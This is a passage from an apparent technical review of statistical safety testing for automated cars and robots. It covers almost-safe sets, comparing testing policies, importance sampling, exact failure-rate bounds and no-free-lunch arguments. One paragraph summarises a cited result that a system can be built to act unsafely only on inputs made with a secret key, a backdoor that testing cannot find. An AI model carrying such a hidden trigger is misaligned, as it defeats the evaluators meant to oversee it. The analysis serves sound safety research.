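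If all starting states are equally likely, the share of states outside the safe region estimates the failure rate. Weng and colleagues obtained 1.08% this way, with an average of 5,250 runs per map, and 1.09% from 50,000 random runs. They conclude that random testing needed nearly ten times as many runs. But the 1.08% comes from the average size of the maps over repeated trials, so it doesn't show how accurate an estimate from a single map would be. Random testing has a relative standard error of about 13% with 5,250 runs and 4% with 50,000, and a fair comparison would also need the relative standard error of estimates from single maps.

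The experiment also included two policies for the second robot, both of which allowed the same actions. With one, the robot headed for its own goals. With the other, it predicted the tested robot's path and tried to intercept it. Weng and colleagues argue that two policies lead to the same safe set as ε, β and δ approach zero if both allow the same actions that could push the system out of the set. How often the robot takes these actions affects the failure rate but not the final set. The safe sets found with the two policies differed in average size at larger values of ε and nearly matched at ε = 0.001.

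The intercepting policy needed fewer runs to reach a stable map, an advantage that Weng and colleagues expected in 2021 from more dangerous policies in general. Their later impossibility theorem rules out this advantage only on average over all possible systems. This experiment shows that the choice of policy can save runs on a particular system, even when the policies have the same coverage.

### Comparing two policies step by step

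Mapping both safe sets would show which policy is more aggressive, but it takes many runs. Weng and colleagues suggest a procedure that often requires mapping only one. The tester guesses which policy is more aggressive, calls it policy 1, and then tests whether it is at least as aggressive as policy 2.

The tester maps Φ₁, the largest almost-safe set for policy 1. The next step is to draw starting states from Φ₁ and run policy 2 from each of them, up to the N runs that the zero-failure bound requires. If the claim is true, the car should stay safe in these runs, since it was almost always safe from the same states against the harsher policy. There are four possible outcomes:

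| What happens when policy 2 starts inside Φ₁ | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A run ends in a failure | Reject the claim |
| All N runs stay inside Φ₁ | Accept the claim |
| No run fails, but some leave Φ₁ and reach only rare new states | Accept the claim |
| No run fails, but some leave Φ₁ and reach common new states | Map Φ₂ as well, and accept the claim if it contains Φ₁ |

New states count as rare if

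P(new states) / P(Φ₁ and the new states together) < ε

where P is the probability of drawing those states as starting states. For example, with 9,000 equally likely states in Φ₁ and ε = 0.01, the runs may reach up to 90 new states before the tester has to map Φ₂.

This comparison takes fewer runs because the tester doesn't have to map policy 2's safe set, Φ₂. For the walking robot, running policy 2 from inside Φ₁ took 30% to 50% as many runs as mapping Φ₂. The reduction depends on the tester's initial guess. If the claim is rejected, policy 2 may be more aggressive, or the two policies may be incomparable. To find out which, the tester has to map Φ₂ and repeat the procedure with the roles reversed.

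Rejecting a claim of almost safety after a single failure is also stricter than the definition. If 0.5% of runs from Φ₁ fail against policy 2 and no others leave Φ₁, then Φ₁ is almost safe against policy 2 at ε = 0.01. But the tester has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure in 917 runs and rejecting the claim.

The rule for rare new states errs in the other direction. Weng and colleagues reason that states unlikely to occur might not need testing, but the formula measures how often a tester would draw a state as a starting point, not how often policy 2 leads there. Suppose policy 2 ends every run with the car 1 m behind the lead car at 25 m/s. Few tests would start in that state, so the tester would count it as rare and accept the claim, even if the car collides a moment after the run ends. Longer runs, or a few extra runs from the new states, would reveal the collision.

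### When the tolerance grows

Weng and colleagues say that safety against the more aggressive policy carries over to the less aggressive one within a controllable level of accuracy. They don't calculate how that accuracy changes when one safe set is much smaller than the other, but the change follows from their definitions.

Suppose all states are equally likely, Φ₂ contains 10,000 of them, and Φ₁ contains 1,000 of those. Policy 1 is then more aggressive. With ε = 0.01, runs from up to 100 states in Φ₂ may fail against policy 2. The definition sets no limit on where these states are, so all 100 could be in Φ₁. In that case, the car fails against the milder policy from 10% of the states in Φ₁, ten times the tolerance. In general,

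largest share of Φ₁ that may fail against policy 2 = ε × |Φ₂|/|Φ₁|

where the bars denote the number of states, up to a maximum of 100%. A regulator who approves the car for Φ₁ could therefore be wrong about one starting state in ten.

This worst case requires the milder policy to be dangerous mainly where the harsher one is not. That is probably uncommon, but the example of the follower that copies the lead car shows it is possible. The worst case can arise only when the tester relies on comparing two complete maps. If the tester instead does 917 runs of policy 2 from Φ₁ and none fail, the zero-failure bound limits the share of failing runs from Φ₁ itself to 1%. These runs are therefore worth doing even if the tester already has both maps.

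The tolerance also makes "the largest almost-safe set" ambiguous. Suppose 9,000 states are completely safe for a car against some policy. With ε = 0.01, a tester can add any 90 unsafe states to the set, since 90 out of 9,090 is just under 1%. Two maps of the same policy might include different unsafe states, so neither contains the other. Under strict inclusion, the policy would be incomparable with itself. Small differences between two maps therefore shouldn't count as evidence that two policies are incomparable.

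### When the tester tries many candidate sets

The zero-failure bound assumes that the tester fixes the set before drawing the runs. During mapping, each change to the set creates a new candidate, and the tester stops at the first one that passes. Resetting the count of clean runs gives every candidate its own test. But each unsafe candidate still has a chance of up to β of passing by luck, so with several candidates the overall chance of accepting an unsafe one can exceed β. Weng and colleagues state the confidence level of the final map as 1 − β, without adjusting for the number of candidates.

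If the tester tries K candidates, the probability that one passes without being almost safe is at most

β + β + … + β = Kβ

With β = 0.0001, this limit is 1% for 100 candidates and 10% for 1,000. The real probability is likely to be lower, because most rejected candidates are clearly unsafe. If 2% of runs would leave a candidate set, the chance that none of 917 runs leaves it is about one in 100 million. This chance is close to β only for candidates whose share of runs leaving the set is just above the tolerance.

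If the tester can limit the number of candidates to K in advance, replacing β with β/K restores the original guarantee. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, each candidate then needs 1,604 clean runs instead of 917. If the number is unknown, the tester can finish the map as usual and then check the final set with 917 new runs. If all the new runs stay inside the set, the original limit of β applies however many candidates came before, because the set was fixed before those runs began.

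## The case for comparing methods by a shared failure rate

A map of safe starting states doesn't show how often a car will crash, because the car may be unsafe from many states that real traffic almost never reaches, or from a few that it reaches every day. Engineers who study software reliability argue that what matters is how often a system will fail in use, so they judge a testing method by how well it estimates that rate. Two methods that estimate the same failure rate can be compared even if they choose completely different test cases.

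Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, apply this view to automated vehicles. Their failure rate is the p of the earlier sections, counted per driving scenario. If scenarios fall into types, such as hard braking and cut-ins, then

p = Σ (share of type i in real operation) × (failure rate within type i)

The car described earlier collided in one of every 20 braking runs and one of every 60 cut-in runs. Suppose hard braking happens in one of every 2,000 real encounters and a cut-in happens in one of every 100. Braking then causes a collision in one of every 40,000 encounters, and cut-ins cause one in every 6,000. Cut-ins therefore cause nearly seven times as many collisions, although a single cut-in is less likely to end in one.

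### Why fixing more faults can improve safety less

Tests that target dangerous scenarios may find many faults and still do little for safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1980 study of large IBM software systems, in which E. Adams found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding and fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Random testing tends to find the frequent faults first, because it triggers each fault as often as real users would.

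This doesn't make random testing better in general, as Zhao and colleagues show with a simple model. The system has one fault, which causes it to fail at rate p. If a test reveals the fault, the developer removes it completely and adds no new ones. After n random tests, the expected failure rate is

p(1 − p)ⁿ

If each targeted test reveals the fault with probability d, the expected rate is p(1 − d)ⁿ, which is lower whenever d is greater than p.

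The result is less obvious if the tester divides the tests equally among scenario types and the fault affects only one. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 tests across ten types, and the fault makes the car fail in 1% of scenarios of the affected type.

| Share of affected type in traffic | Failure rate before testing | Expected rate after 1,000 random tests | Expected rate after 100 tests of each type |
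|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 0.0000099 | 0.0000037 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.000033 | 0.0018 |

Random testing would run about one test of the rare type and 500 of the common one, while equal division would run 100 of each. Equal division is therefore better if the affected type makes up less than about a tenth of traffic, and random testing is better otherwise. (The paper's last sentence on this second case reverses the comparison.) The tester usually doesn't know which type contains the fault, so they can't use the model to choose a method in advance.

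### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two estimates of a failure rate are comparable only if they describe the same system, the same kind of failure and the same reference distribution. Tests in a simulator may not meet the first requirement. In a made-up example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They calculate an 83% chance that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, and reject the simulator because they required 95%. This check is of little use for rare failures. A car that fails once in 100,000 scenarios has a 99.5% chance of completing 500 road tests without a failure, and a simulator that never produces failures would then appear to match it.

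The definition of failure can reverse a ranking. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested robot controllers that a buyer might receive from a vendor as a black box. On one simulated task, a controller trained without a safety penalty always reached its goal but exceeded the safety limit in 12.3% of runs. One trained with the penalty missed the goal in 5.8% of runs and exceeded the limit in 2.0%. The first controller ranks higher if only missed goals count as failures, but the second ranks higher if exceeding the limit counts too.

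The reference distribution can matter even more. GS and colleagues tested another controller that failed in 2.9% of runs with perfect sensors and in 38.9% when they added random sensor noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range. Two testers who assumed different amounts of noise could both measure correctly and get failure rates that differ by a factor of 13.

Both methods must also give every failure that can occur in use some chance of appearing in a test. Otherwise, weighting the results can't correct for how the tester chose the tests.

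The testers must then aim for the same precision. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, state the requirement as

P(|estimate − p| > r × p) ≤ β

where r is the largest acceptable relative error and β is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. It is easy to confuse this with a standard error. For p = 0.00001, random testing needs ten million runs for a standard error of 10%, but about 38 million to land within 10% of the truth 95% of the time. A developer who used the looser standard for a new method and the stricter one for random testing would overstate the improvement by a factor of almost four.

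Finally, a comparison has to count all the work each method needs. For the drone in the wind, the cross-entropy method used 3,000 runs to build its proposal and another 1,500 to estimate the crash rate. Engineers may also need weeks to write a danger score or build a traffic model, and the number of runs doesn't include this work. Suppose the set-up takes two weeks and each run takes ten seconds. For a car that fails once in 1,000 runs, random testing reaches a standard error of 10% in under twelve days, before the other method has started. For a car that fails once in 100,000 runs, random testing takes more than three years, so the two-week set-up is worthwhile.

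### When a test misses one kind of failure

An estimate can look precise and still be wrong by half if the tester almost never samples one kind of failure. Suppose a car has a failure rate of 0.00001, and half of the failures are collisions after hard braking while the other half happen because the radar drops out. The tester knows about hard braking but not about the radar, so one test in ten ends in a hard-braking collision and only one in a million in a radar failure.

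In 900 runs, the tester sees about 90 hard-braking collisions, each with a weight of 0.000005/0.1 = 0.00005. The chance of seeing any radar failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900 ≈ 0.0009

or less than 0.1%. In nearly every such test, the estimate is therefore close to

90 × 0.00005/900 = 0.000005

which is half the true rate. The tester would calculate a relative standard error of about 10% and report that the rate probably lies between 0.000004 and 0.000006.

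The estimate is still unbiased, because radar failures have some chance of appearing. Each has a weight of 5 (0.000005/0.000001), so a single one in 900 runs raises the estimate to more than 500 times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. The true relative standard error is about 1,670%, not 10%. Reducing it to 10% would take 25 million runs, more than the 10 million that random testing needs. If radar failures had no chance of appearing, the estimate would stay at half the true rate however many runs the tester added.

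In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) explain that the usual check can't reveal the problem because the tester calculates the variance from the runs so far, none of which has produced a failure with a huge weight. For a class of problems built from sums of random variables, Choi and Glynn prove that an estimate from too few runs settles on the probability of a smaller event inside the one the tester wanted to measure. In the example, this smaller event is a hard-braking collision.

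More generally, *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that a small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate. A tester who stops when the estimated variance falls below any given tolerance will probably stop within a number of runs that depends only on that tolerance. An accurate estimate can require far more runs.

Arief and colleagues warn of the same undetected underestimates in safety testing and propose estimating an upper limit on the failure rate instead. They train a neural network on earlier runs to draw a boundary that encloses all failures, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a case falls inside it. If the boundary is too wide, the limit is too high but still valid. The guarantee requires that a failing case never becomes safe when its variables get more extreme. This condition could hold for braking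 force and speed, but a tester who doesn't know about the radar can't check whether it holds for radar dropouts.

Random runs provide some protection without this assumption. If about 600,000 of them produce no failures except hard-braking collisions, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that all other failures combined are less common than the radar failures in the example.

### Exact limits from random testing

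Random runs all have the same weight, so the tester only has to count failures. If the runs are independent, the number of failures k in N runs follows the binomial distribution, and the tester can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate that is valid for any number of runs. GS and colleagues use the *Clopper–Pearson* limit, which is the value of p that solves

P(k or fewer failures in N runs) = Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(N − j) = β

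where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, and C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N runs. At any higher failure rate, the tester would have had less than a β chance of seeing so few failures. With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p)^N = β, which is the zero-failure bound used earlier to check almost-safe sets.

The more common way to calculate a confidence interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, is unreliable when failures are rare. If none occur, the estimated standard error is zero, so the calculation gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

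The table shows how many runs a tester needs to establish a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

| Failures seen | Runs needed (GS and colleagues) | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, because the tester must distinguish an acceptable system from one that is slightly worse.

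GS and colleagues made the runs independent by starting each one from a new random state with new random noise. They ran each controller 10,000 times at each noise setting. One controller for a simulated four-legged robot failed 81 times without added noise, which gave an upper limit of 1.04% on its failure rate after correcting for testing several noise settings at once.

They also suggest saving runs by starting small and continuing only if certification still looks feasible. A tester who does this without a further correction loses the guarantee. Suppose a system's true failure rate is just above 5%. The tester checks after 45, 77 and 105 runs, and accepts the system as soon as the result meets the requirement in the table. The chance of wrongly accepting it is about 10% at the first check, but about 18% over all three. The tester could avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance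 or by dividing β among the planned checks.

The Clopper–Pearson limit doesn't apply to importance sampling, because weighted failures don't follow a binomial distribution. The limit also doesn't cover conditions outside the reference distribution. The controller that failed in 2.9% of runs with perfect sensors met the 5% requirement, but the certificate would not have helped a buyer whose sensors were noisy.

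### Contexts absent from testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how large the error can be when a dangerous context is rare in testing but common in use. The paper is about AI models in general, and one example is an automated car that developers rarely test in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

Suppose there are two possible cars. One is safe everywhere, and the other behaves the same except in snow, where it is unsafe. Let a be the chance that a test includes snow, b the share of real drives with snow, and L the increase in the unsafe car's failure rate in snow. The cars' failure rates in real use then differ by bL.

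The chance that none of m independent tests includes snow is (1 − a)^m. When this happens, both cars give the same results, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. If the two cars are equally likely, that estimate is wrong by at least bL/2 on average. Srivastava uses a less tight argument and proves that, for at least one of the two cars,

average error ≥ (bL/4)(1 − a)^m

If it snows in one of every 1,000 tests but in half of all real drives, and an unsafe car's failure rate in snow is 10 percentage points higher than a safe car's, their overall failure rates on real drives differ by five points. After 100 tests, the average error in the estimated failure rate is at least 1.1 points for one of the two cars. If the tests never include snow, this lower bound stays at 1.25 points no matter how many tests are run.

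A tester who draws tests at random needs 1,000 of them on average to get one with snow, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. Srivastava assumes that a single snowy test is enough to tell the cars apart, but the tester may need more. If the unsafe car collides in one snowy drive out of ten and the other never does, a tester who records only collisions needs ten times as many tests.

The same reasoning applies to the missing radar failures. Imagine a second car that has the same hard-braking collisions but a perfect radar. After 900 runs, the tester would almost certainly have the same results for both cars, although one fails twice as often as the other.

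Srivastava also considers testers who use earlier results to choose the next test. The proof scatters the unsafe inputs as if at random, so every new test has the same chance a of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned. This resembles the shuffled systems behind the no-free-lunch theorem, where near misses give no information. The resulting bound is

average error ≥ (aL/4)(1 − ma)

This bound contains a instead of b because randomly scattered inputs are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. With the same numbers as before, it is about 500 times smaller than the bound for random tests. It shows that choosing tests cleverly can't find a danger that has no pattern, but it doesn't show that a large danger will stay hidden from a tester who can choose the tests.

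Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a danger that is common in use but practically impossible to find. The system behaves unsafely only on inputs that someone with a secret key can produce. This could describe deliberate sabotage but not a natural hazard such as snow, and the result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

All these bounds describe the worst case, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical systems have such hidden contexts. A tester who knows a car will be sold where it snows can test it in snow. The bounds matter most when nobody has thought of the context, because more tests of the same kind then do little or nothing to reveal it.

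### The reply from those who search for failures

Testers who search for failures can object that nobody knows the reference distribution. The earlier car collides in 1% of hard-braking encounters, and its failure rate of 0.00001 depends on the assumption that hard braking happens in one encounter out of 1,000. If the true figure is three out of 1,000, the failure rate is three times as high, and no number of extra runs will reveal the mistake. A collision found by search shows a real fault in the car even if the traffic model is wrong, provided the situation can occur.

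Zhao and colleagues list estimating real operating conditions as an open problem, along with changes over time from new roads and roadworks. Publishing the failure rate for each type of scenario would partly solve this. The 1% figure doesn't depend on how often drivers brake hard, so a regulator could recalculate the total when traffic data improve. Separate rates don't help if the mix of cases within a type changes, for example because drivers start braking harder.

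A developer may also need to find and fix faults before a failure rate is useful. Suppose an early prototype fails once in 1,000 runs. Random testing would need 100,000 runs to measure that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, and the result would be out of date once the developer changed the software. A search that found one collision in 50 runs would give the developer a failure to replay and fix. Zhao and colleagues accept that targeted tests generally suit debugging and random tests suit deciding whether to approve a system, although they know of exceptions to both.

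Rare faults can also matter more than the IBM example suggests. In a fleet of 100,000 cars in constant use, a 5,000-year fault would cause about 20 failures a year. Once the developer has removed the frequent faults, all remaining failures come from rare ones, which random testing takes longest to find.

A list of failures from a search doesn't show which ones to fix first. A developer who knows of ten failures and has time to fix three still has to estimate how often each would occur on the road.

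## Does the equality result apply to real robots and vehicles?

According to Weng and colleagues' impossibility theorem, testing methods with the same coverage need the same number of runs on average when the tester knows nothing about the system. The theorem is relevant to testing a real car only if its proof holds for runs longer than one time step and real systems resemble the arbitrary systems included in the average.

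### A two-step counterexample

Weng and colleagues assume that every rule f for moving from one state to the next is equally likely, but their proof relies on every function from complete test cases to complete runs being equally likely. The two assumptions are the same only for runs of one step. The following counterexample doesn't come from their paper, but it is small enough to verify by hand.

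Suppose a system has three states, 1, 2 and F, where F is a failure and a run that reaches F stays there. The tester can take action a or action b. Each action can lead from state 1 or state 2 to any of the three states, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible systems, all equally likely. The tester starts in state 1 and chooses two actions in advance.

| Where action a leads from state 1 | Systems | Failures with (a, a) | Failures with (a, b) |
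|---|---|---|---|
| F | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| State 2 | 27 | 9 | 9 |
| State 1 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 81 | 36 | 45 |

The totals differ because in some systems action a leads from state 1 back to state 1. In those systems, the test case (a, a) repeats a step that was just safe and, because the system is deterministic, will be safe again, whereas (a, b) takes a new step, which fails in a third of them.

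A method that starts with (a, b) therefore has a 56% chance of finding a failure in its first run, while one that starts with (a, a) has a 44% chance. Both methods can go on to run the same test cases, so by the theorem these probabilities should be equal.

In the journal version's appendix, Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the function from test cases to runs isn't uniformly distributed over all such functions. They argue that each step of a run is uniform over some smaller set of functions, and conclude that the complete run is too. But then every test case in the smaller set would have the same chance of failing, which isn't true of any set that includes both (a, a) and (a, b). These two test cases also differ in their possible runs, since (a, b) can produce seven and (a, a) only five.

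### Test cases that overlap

The proof also assumes that a new test case can still produce any run, whatever the earlier runs were. This assumption fails when two test cases begin in the same way, because the tester already knows from the first run how the second will start.

Suppose every untried step has a 0.1 chance of failure, and there are so many states that runs rarely cross by accident. Two test cases of two steps each contain four different steps if they share none, and three if they share the first. The chances of finding at least one failure are

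no shared steps: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344

shared first step: 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

The difference grows with the length of the runs. Take nine test cases of ten steps each, with a 1% chance of failure at every untried step. If the test cases differ only in their last action, they contain 18 different steps and have a 17% chance of revealing a failure. If they all start in different states, they contain 90 different steps and have a 60% chance. Under these assumptions, a search that keeps changing only the end of a promising run would do worse than random testing.

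Overlap between test cases can help when the stopping rule requires several failures. Suppose the tester runs (b, a) from state 2 and the first step fails, as it does in 27 of the 81 systems. Running (b, b) from state 2 begins with the same step, so it fails in all 27. Running (a, a) from state 1 instead would produce a second failure in only 12 of them. A tester who needs two failures is therefore more likely to get the second by repeating the step that failed, although this reveals the same fault twice.

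### When equality does hold

The equality holds when test cases have a single step. Each test case is then one combination of state and action, so no two test cases share a step, and f itself maps test cases to runs.

The equality result also holds for longer runs if the tester assumes that every function from complete test cases to complete runs is equally likely. But this assumption is much stranger than "a robot can do anything", because it allows the test cases (a, a) and (a, b) to lead to different states after the first step, even though the tester has done the same thing up to that point. For that to happen, the braking car would have to react to what the lead car was going to do later.

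Hidden memory partly supports applying the theorem to real vehicles. A real car's recorded state omits much of what its software holds in memory, so repeating an action in the same recorded state may give a different result. If every possible history has its own independent outcome, (a, a) and (a, b) each fail with probability 5/9. But overlap between runs still matters, because two runs that begin identically build up the same memory.

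Random disturbances narrow the gap but don't close it. If every distribution over the three next states is equally likely for each combination of state and action, as in the extension Weng and colleagues sketch, (a, a) fails with probability 52.8% and (a, b) with probability 55.6%. The gap remains because a step that was safe once is more likely to be safe again than an untried step.

The theorem is therefore false for runs of several steps under the assumption Weng and colleagues state. A weaker result holds if all one-step rules are equally likely. In that case, a near miss gives no information about steps the tester hasn't tried, and the only way to find a first failure sooner is to try more new steps per run. The original no-free-lunch theorem still holds, because it concerns functions that give each input a single score.

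### What physics rules out

Even a correct proof would apply only to systems with no limits on their behavior. Weng and colleagues concede that the vehicles in their own case study have such limits. An engine can't produce every acceleration on demand, a car can't slide sideways at will, and a car that has braked to a stop normally stays there. They conclude that the theorem is "not valid" for the full range of states they tested, even if the decision-making software is a black box.

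In the braking-car example, these limits rule out most next states. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s and each time step lasts one second. If the follower can't brake harder than 10 m/s² or accelerate faster than 4 m/s², its speed after one step is between 10 and 24 m/s, which gives 15 possible values in steps of 1 m/s. The tester sets the lead car's speed, and if each car's acceleration is constant during the step, the speeds determine the new gap. There are therefore about 15 possible next states, compared with 34,477 under the theorem's assumption.

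Now suppose the tester knows nothing about the follower's software and considers all 15 speeds equally likely.

| Starting gap | Lead car's action | Chance of a collision within one second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Brakes at 6 m/s² | 27% |
| 3 m | Accelerates at 2 m/s² | 0% |
| 15 m | Brakes at 6 m/s² | 0% |

With a 3 m gap and a braking lead car, the follower collides if its speed rises above 20 m/s, as it does for four of the 15 values. In the other two situations, none of the 15 causes a collision. So even a regulator who has never seen the software has good reason to test short gaps and hard braking first. The argument that no state or action is dangerous in itself holds only if the tester knows neither the physics nor the software.

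Weng and colleagues reply that parts of the state space may still behave like a black box, and that no testing policy in their driving tests was the most dangerous from every starting state. The second point doesn't support the theorem, because those policies had different coverage and the theorem applies only to same-coverage methods. They also expect more complex robots to come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. More complex software may well make it harder to predict which of the 15 speeds a car will choose, but it doesn't increase the number of speeds the car can reach.

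### How little structure is enough

Physical limits are only one way to break the equality. Methods perform equally on a set of equally likely systems only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning it includes every shuffle of its members. Such sets are extremely rare, but their number still grows quickly with the number of test cases. There are about 1.5 × 10²³ of them for the 76 pass/fail cases in the hand search. Igel and Toussaint therefore asked whether the problems people face in practice might happen to form closed sets.

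They argue that this is unlikely, because practical problems usually have a notion of neighbouring cases. Suppose changing one car's speed by 1 m/s can never change the smallest gap by more than 5 m. If at least one car that meets this limit has gaps that vary by more than 5 m across all the test cases, the set of cars that meet the limit isn't closed under shuffling. Shuffling that car's results can put its largest and smallest gaps in neighbouring cases, and the shuffled car then breaks the limit, so it isn't in the set.

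The car in the hand search stays within this limit. Its smallest gap ranges from 15 m down to zero in a collision, but differs by at most about 4.6 m between neighbouring cases. With this limit, the tester can also rule out cases without running them. When both cars start at 6 m/s, the follower stops 12 m behind the lead car. Two changes of 1 m/s can reduce this gap by at most 10 m, so the tester can rule out a collision in six other cases from this one run.

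If the tester records only pass or fail, a limit on how much neighbouring results differ doesn't help, because results at any boundary between passes and failures differ as much as possible. For pass/fail results, Igel and Toussaint use the number of local minima, which are isolated failures, meaning failing cases whose neighbours all pass. A set of systems isn't closed under shuffling if none of them has as many isolated failures as shuffling could produce.

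Consider ten cases in a row, such as ten braking strengths, of which exactly two fail. If the failures can be anywhere, every order takes an average of 11/3 = 3.7 runs to find the first one. If the tester knows that the two failures are next to each other, there are nine possible systems, and the order starts to matter:

| Order of testing | Average runs to the first failure |
|---|---|
| Cases 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2.8 |
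| Random order without repeats | 3.7 |
| Cases 1 to 10 in turn | 5.0 |

Testing every second case is fastest because any two neighbouring failures include one even-numbered case. Testing the cases in order is slower than random testing, even though the failures are just as close together. In Igel and Toussaint's terms, a set that isn't closed offers no free lunch but makes a "Free Appetizer" possible.

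### Continuous quantities and small departures

The no-free-lunch theorem described earlier assumes a finite number of inputs, but speeds and distances vary continuously. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) cites a proof by Maurice Clerc that the equality fails for certain classes of continuous functions. Digital equipment has finite precision, so the number of test cases is still finite, but neighbouring cases still give similar results. If the tester changes speeds in steps of 0.1 m/s instead of 1 m/s, neighbouring results in the hand search differ by less than 0.5 m, while the full range is still 15 m. More precise equipment therefore makes the shuffled systems even less realistic.

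Equality also fails for almost every choice of probabilities. It requires any two systems that are shuffles of each other to have exactly the same probability, and Igel and Toussaint point out that a randomly chosen distribution meets this condition with probability zero. But a violation can be too small to matter. In the earlier example with three test cases, the three systems with a single failure each had a probability of 10%. If these probabilities were 10.1%, 10% and 9.9% instead, the best order would need only 0.004 fewer runs on average than its reverse, which no tester would notice. Physical limits violate the condition more seriously because they rule out most shuffled systems altogether.

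Sroka looked for departures from equality on a small problem with four test cases, each scoring 0 or 1. There are 16 possible functions assigning scores to the test cases, and 24 orders in which to run the test cases. Sroka counted the runs each order needed to find the first 0, or four runs if there was none. Every order needed a total of 30 runs across the 16 functions, as the theorem requires. Sroka then built new benchmarks by adding and subtracting these functions, and reports that some orders consistently did better than others on them.

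This is consistent with the theorem. A benchmark that gave equal weight to the sum of every pair of functions would still be closed under permutation, so all orders would tie again. Any differences between orders must come from which combinations the benchmark includes, how much weight it gives them or how it counts runs.

Sroka reports that one order needs three runs for a combined function but four for the same function on its own. The three seems to come from adding the one run needed to find a 0 in the first component to the two needed for the second. But neither of those 0s is a 0 of the combined function, and this order finds one only on its fourth run. The example therefore shows that the numbers of runs for two components don't add up to the number for their sum. It doesn't show that combining functions makes the search faster.

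### When structure favours the wrong method

Real systems clearly don't meet the conditions for equality, but as Wolpert stresses, unequal probabilities don't by themselves favour search or any other method. For example, the tester who worked through the ten cases in turn was right that the order mattered, but chose an order that was worse than random.

His own example compares a search that moves towards low scores with one that moves away from them. For the braking car, the second search would favour test cases with large gaps and would almost certainly take longer to find a collision. But the two perform equally well on average across all functions, so the developers of the first search still need to explain why the systems they test tend to have failures close to near misses.

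A good track record doesn't fully replace such an argument. Suppose a search tool has beaten random testing on 20 cars. According to Wolpert, we can't conclude that it will probably win on the next car unless we assume something about how the cars are related. He acknowledges that scientists make a similar assumption whenever they choose a theory by how well it predicts new data, and that nobody disputes this assumption, though it is hard to express mathematically. A developer can reasonably rely on it too, but should say which cars it covers.

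### What knowledge is worth

How much can a tester gain from knowing where to look, and how much can they lose by being wrong? In the earlier example with nine failures among 10,000 test cases, finding the first took an average of 1,000.1 runs without any knowledge of where they were. Now suppose the tester believes that all nine are in a particular tenth of the cases, for example those with the hardest braking, and tests that tenth first. If the tester is right, the search covers 1,000 cases with nine failures, so the average is

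(1,000 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 100.1 runs.

If that tenth contains no failures, the tester first spends 1,000 runs on it and then searches the other 9,000 cases:

1,000 + (9,000 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 1,900.1 runs.

A guess between these two possibilities saves 900 runs if it is right and adds 900 if it is wrong, so guessing reduces the expected number of runs only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

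A less confident tester can divide the runs between the suspected tenth and the other cases. If every third run comes from the suspected tenth and the rest come from the other cases, the average is about 300 runs if the guess is right and about 1,310 if it is wrong. This strategy beats random testing if the guess has more than about a 31% chance of being right. Mixing some ordinary cases into a search therefore reduces the harm from a wrong guess, but it also reduces the gain from a right one.

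A wrong guess is costly here because the failures are all somewhere else. If the tester's guess is wrong in the sense that the failures could be anywhere, acting on it costs nothing on average, because all orders are then equally good. In the hand search, three of 76 cases ended in a collision. Suppose a tester is 95% sure that the fastest follower behind a slightly slower lead car will collide, and otherwise considers every arrangement of the three collisions equally likely. Testing that case first takes an average of

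0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19.25 = 1.9 runs,

compared with 19.25 for random testing. Complete ignorance about where the failures are is therefore no argument against starting with the cases that seem most dangerous. A tester would need a positive reason to expect failures elsewhere, for example because the maker has already tuned the car on hard-braking tests.

### Stating a prior over systems

The two sides could settle much of their disagreement by stating a *prior*, the probability they give to each way the system might behave before any tests. They could then calculate the average number of runs for each method, but they would still have to agree on whether the prior describes the cars that regulators test.

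For the 76 cases in the hand search, a developer might claim that every car under test reacts after a fixed delay and then brakes steadily, at no more than the lead car's 6 m/s². For any such car, the gap is smallest in the case with the follower at 25 m/s and the lead car at 24 m/s. A car that passes this case passes all 76, so one run is enough to decide whether any of them ends in a collision. A tester who treats every combination of passes and failures as possible would have to run all 76 cases to rule out a collision.

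The developer's claim could be wrong, since a car that sometimes overlooks slow traffic could pass at 25 m/s and collide at 5 m/s. But other engineers can check the claim against braking records, or assign some probability to cars that violate it and recalculate the number of runs. Wolpert observes that designers usually leave their prior implicit when they focus on a class of problems. Weng and colleagues state theirs, so readers can judge how well it fits real cars.

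## How far can any method beat random testing?

In the last example, knowing where failures lie cut the average search from 19 runs to two. Testers often know less. They may expect failures to lie close together without knowing where, or they may only be able to sort test cases into types. Software researchers have studied the value of such partial knowledge since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary programs.

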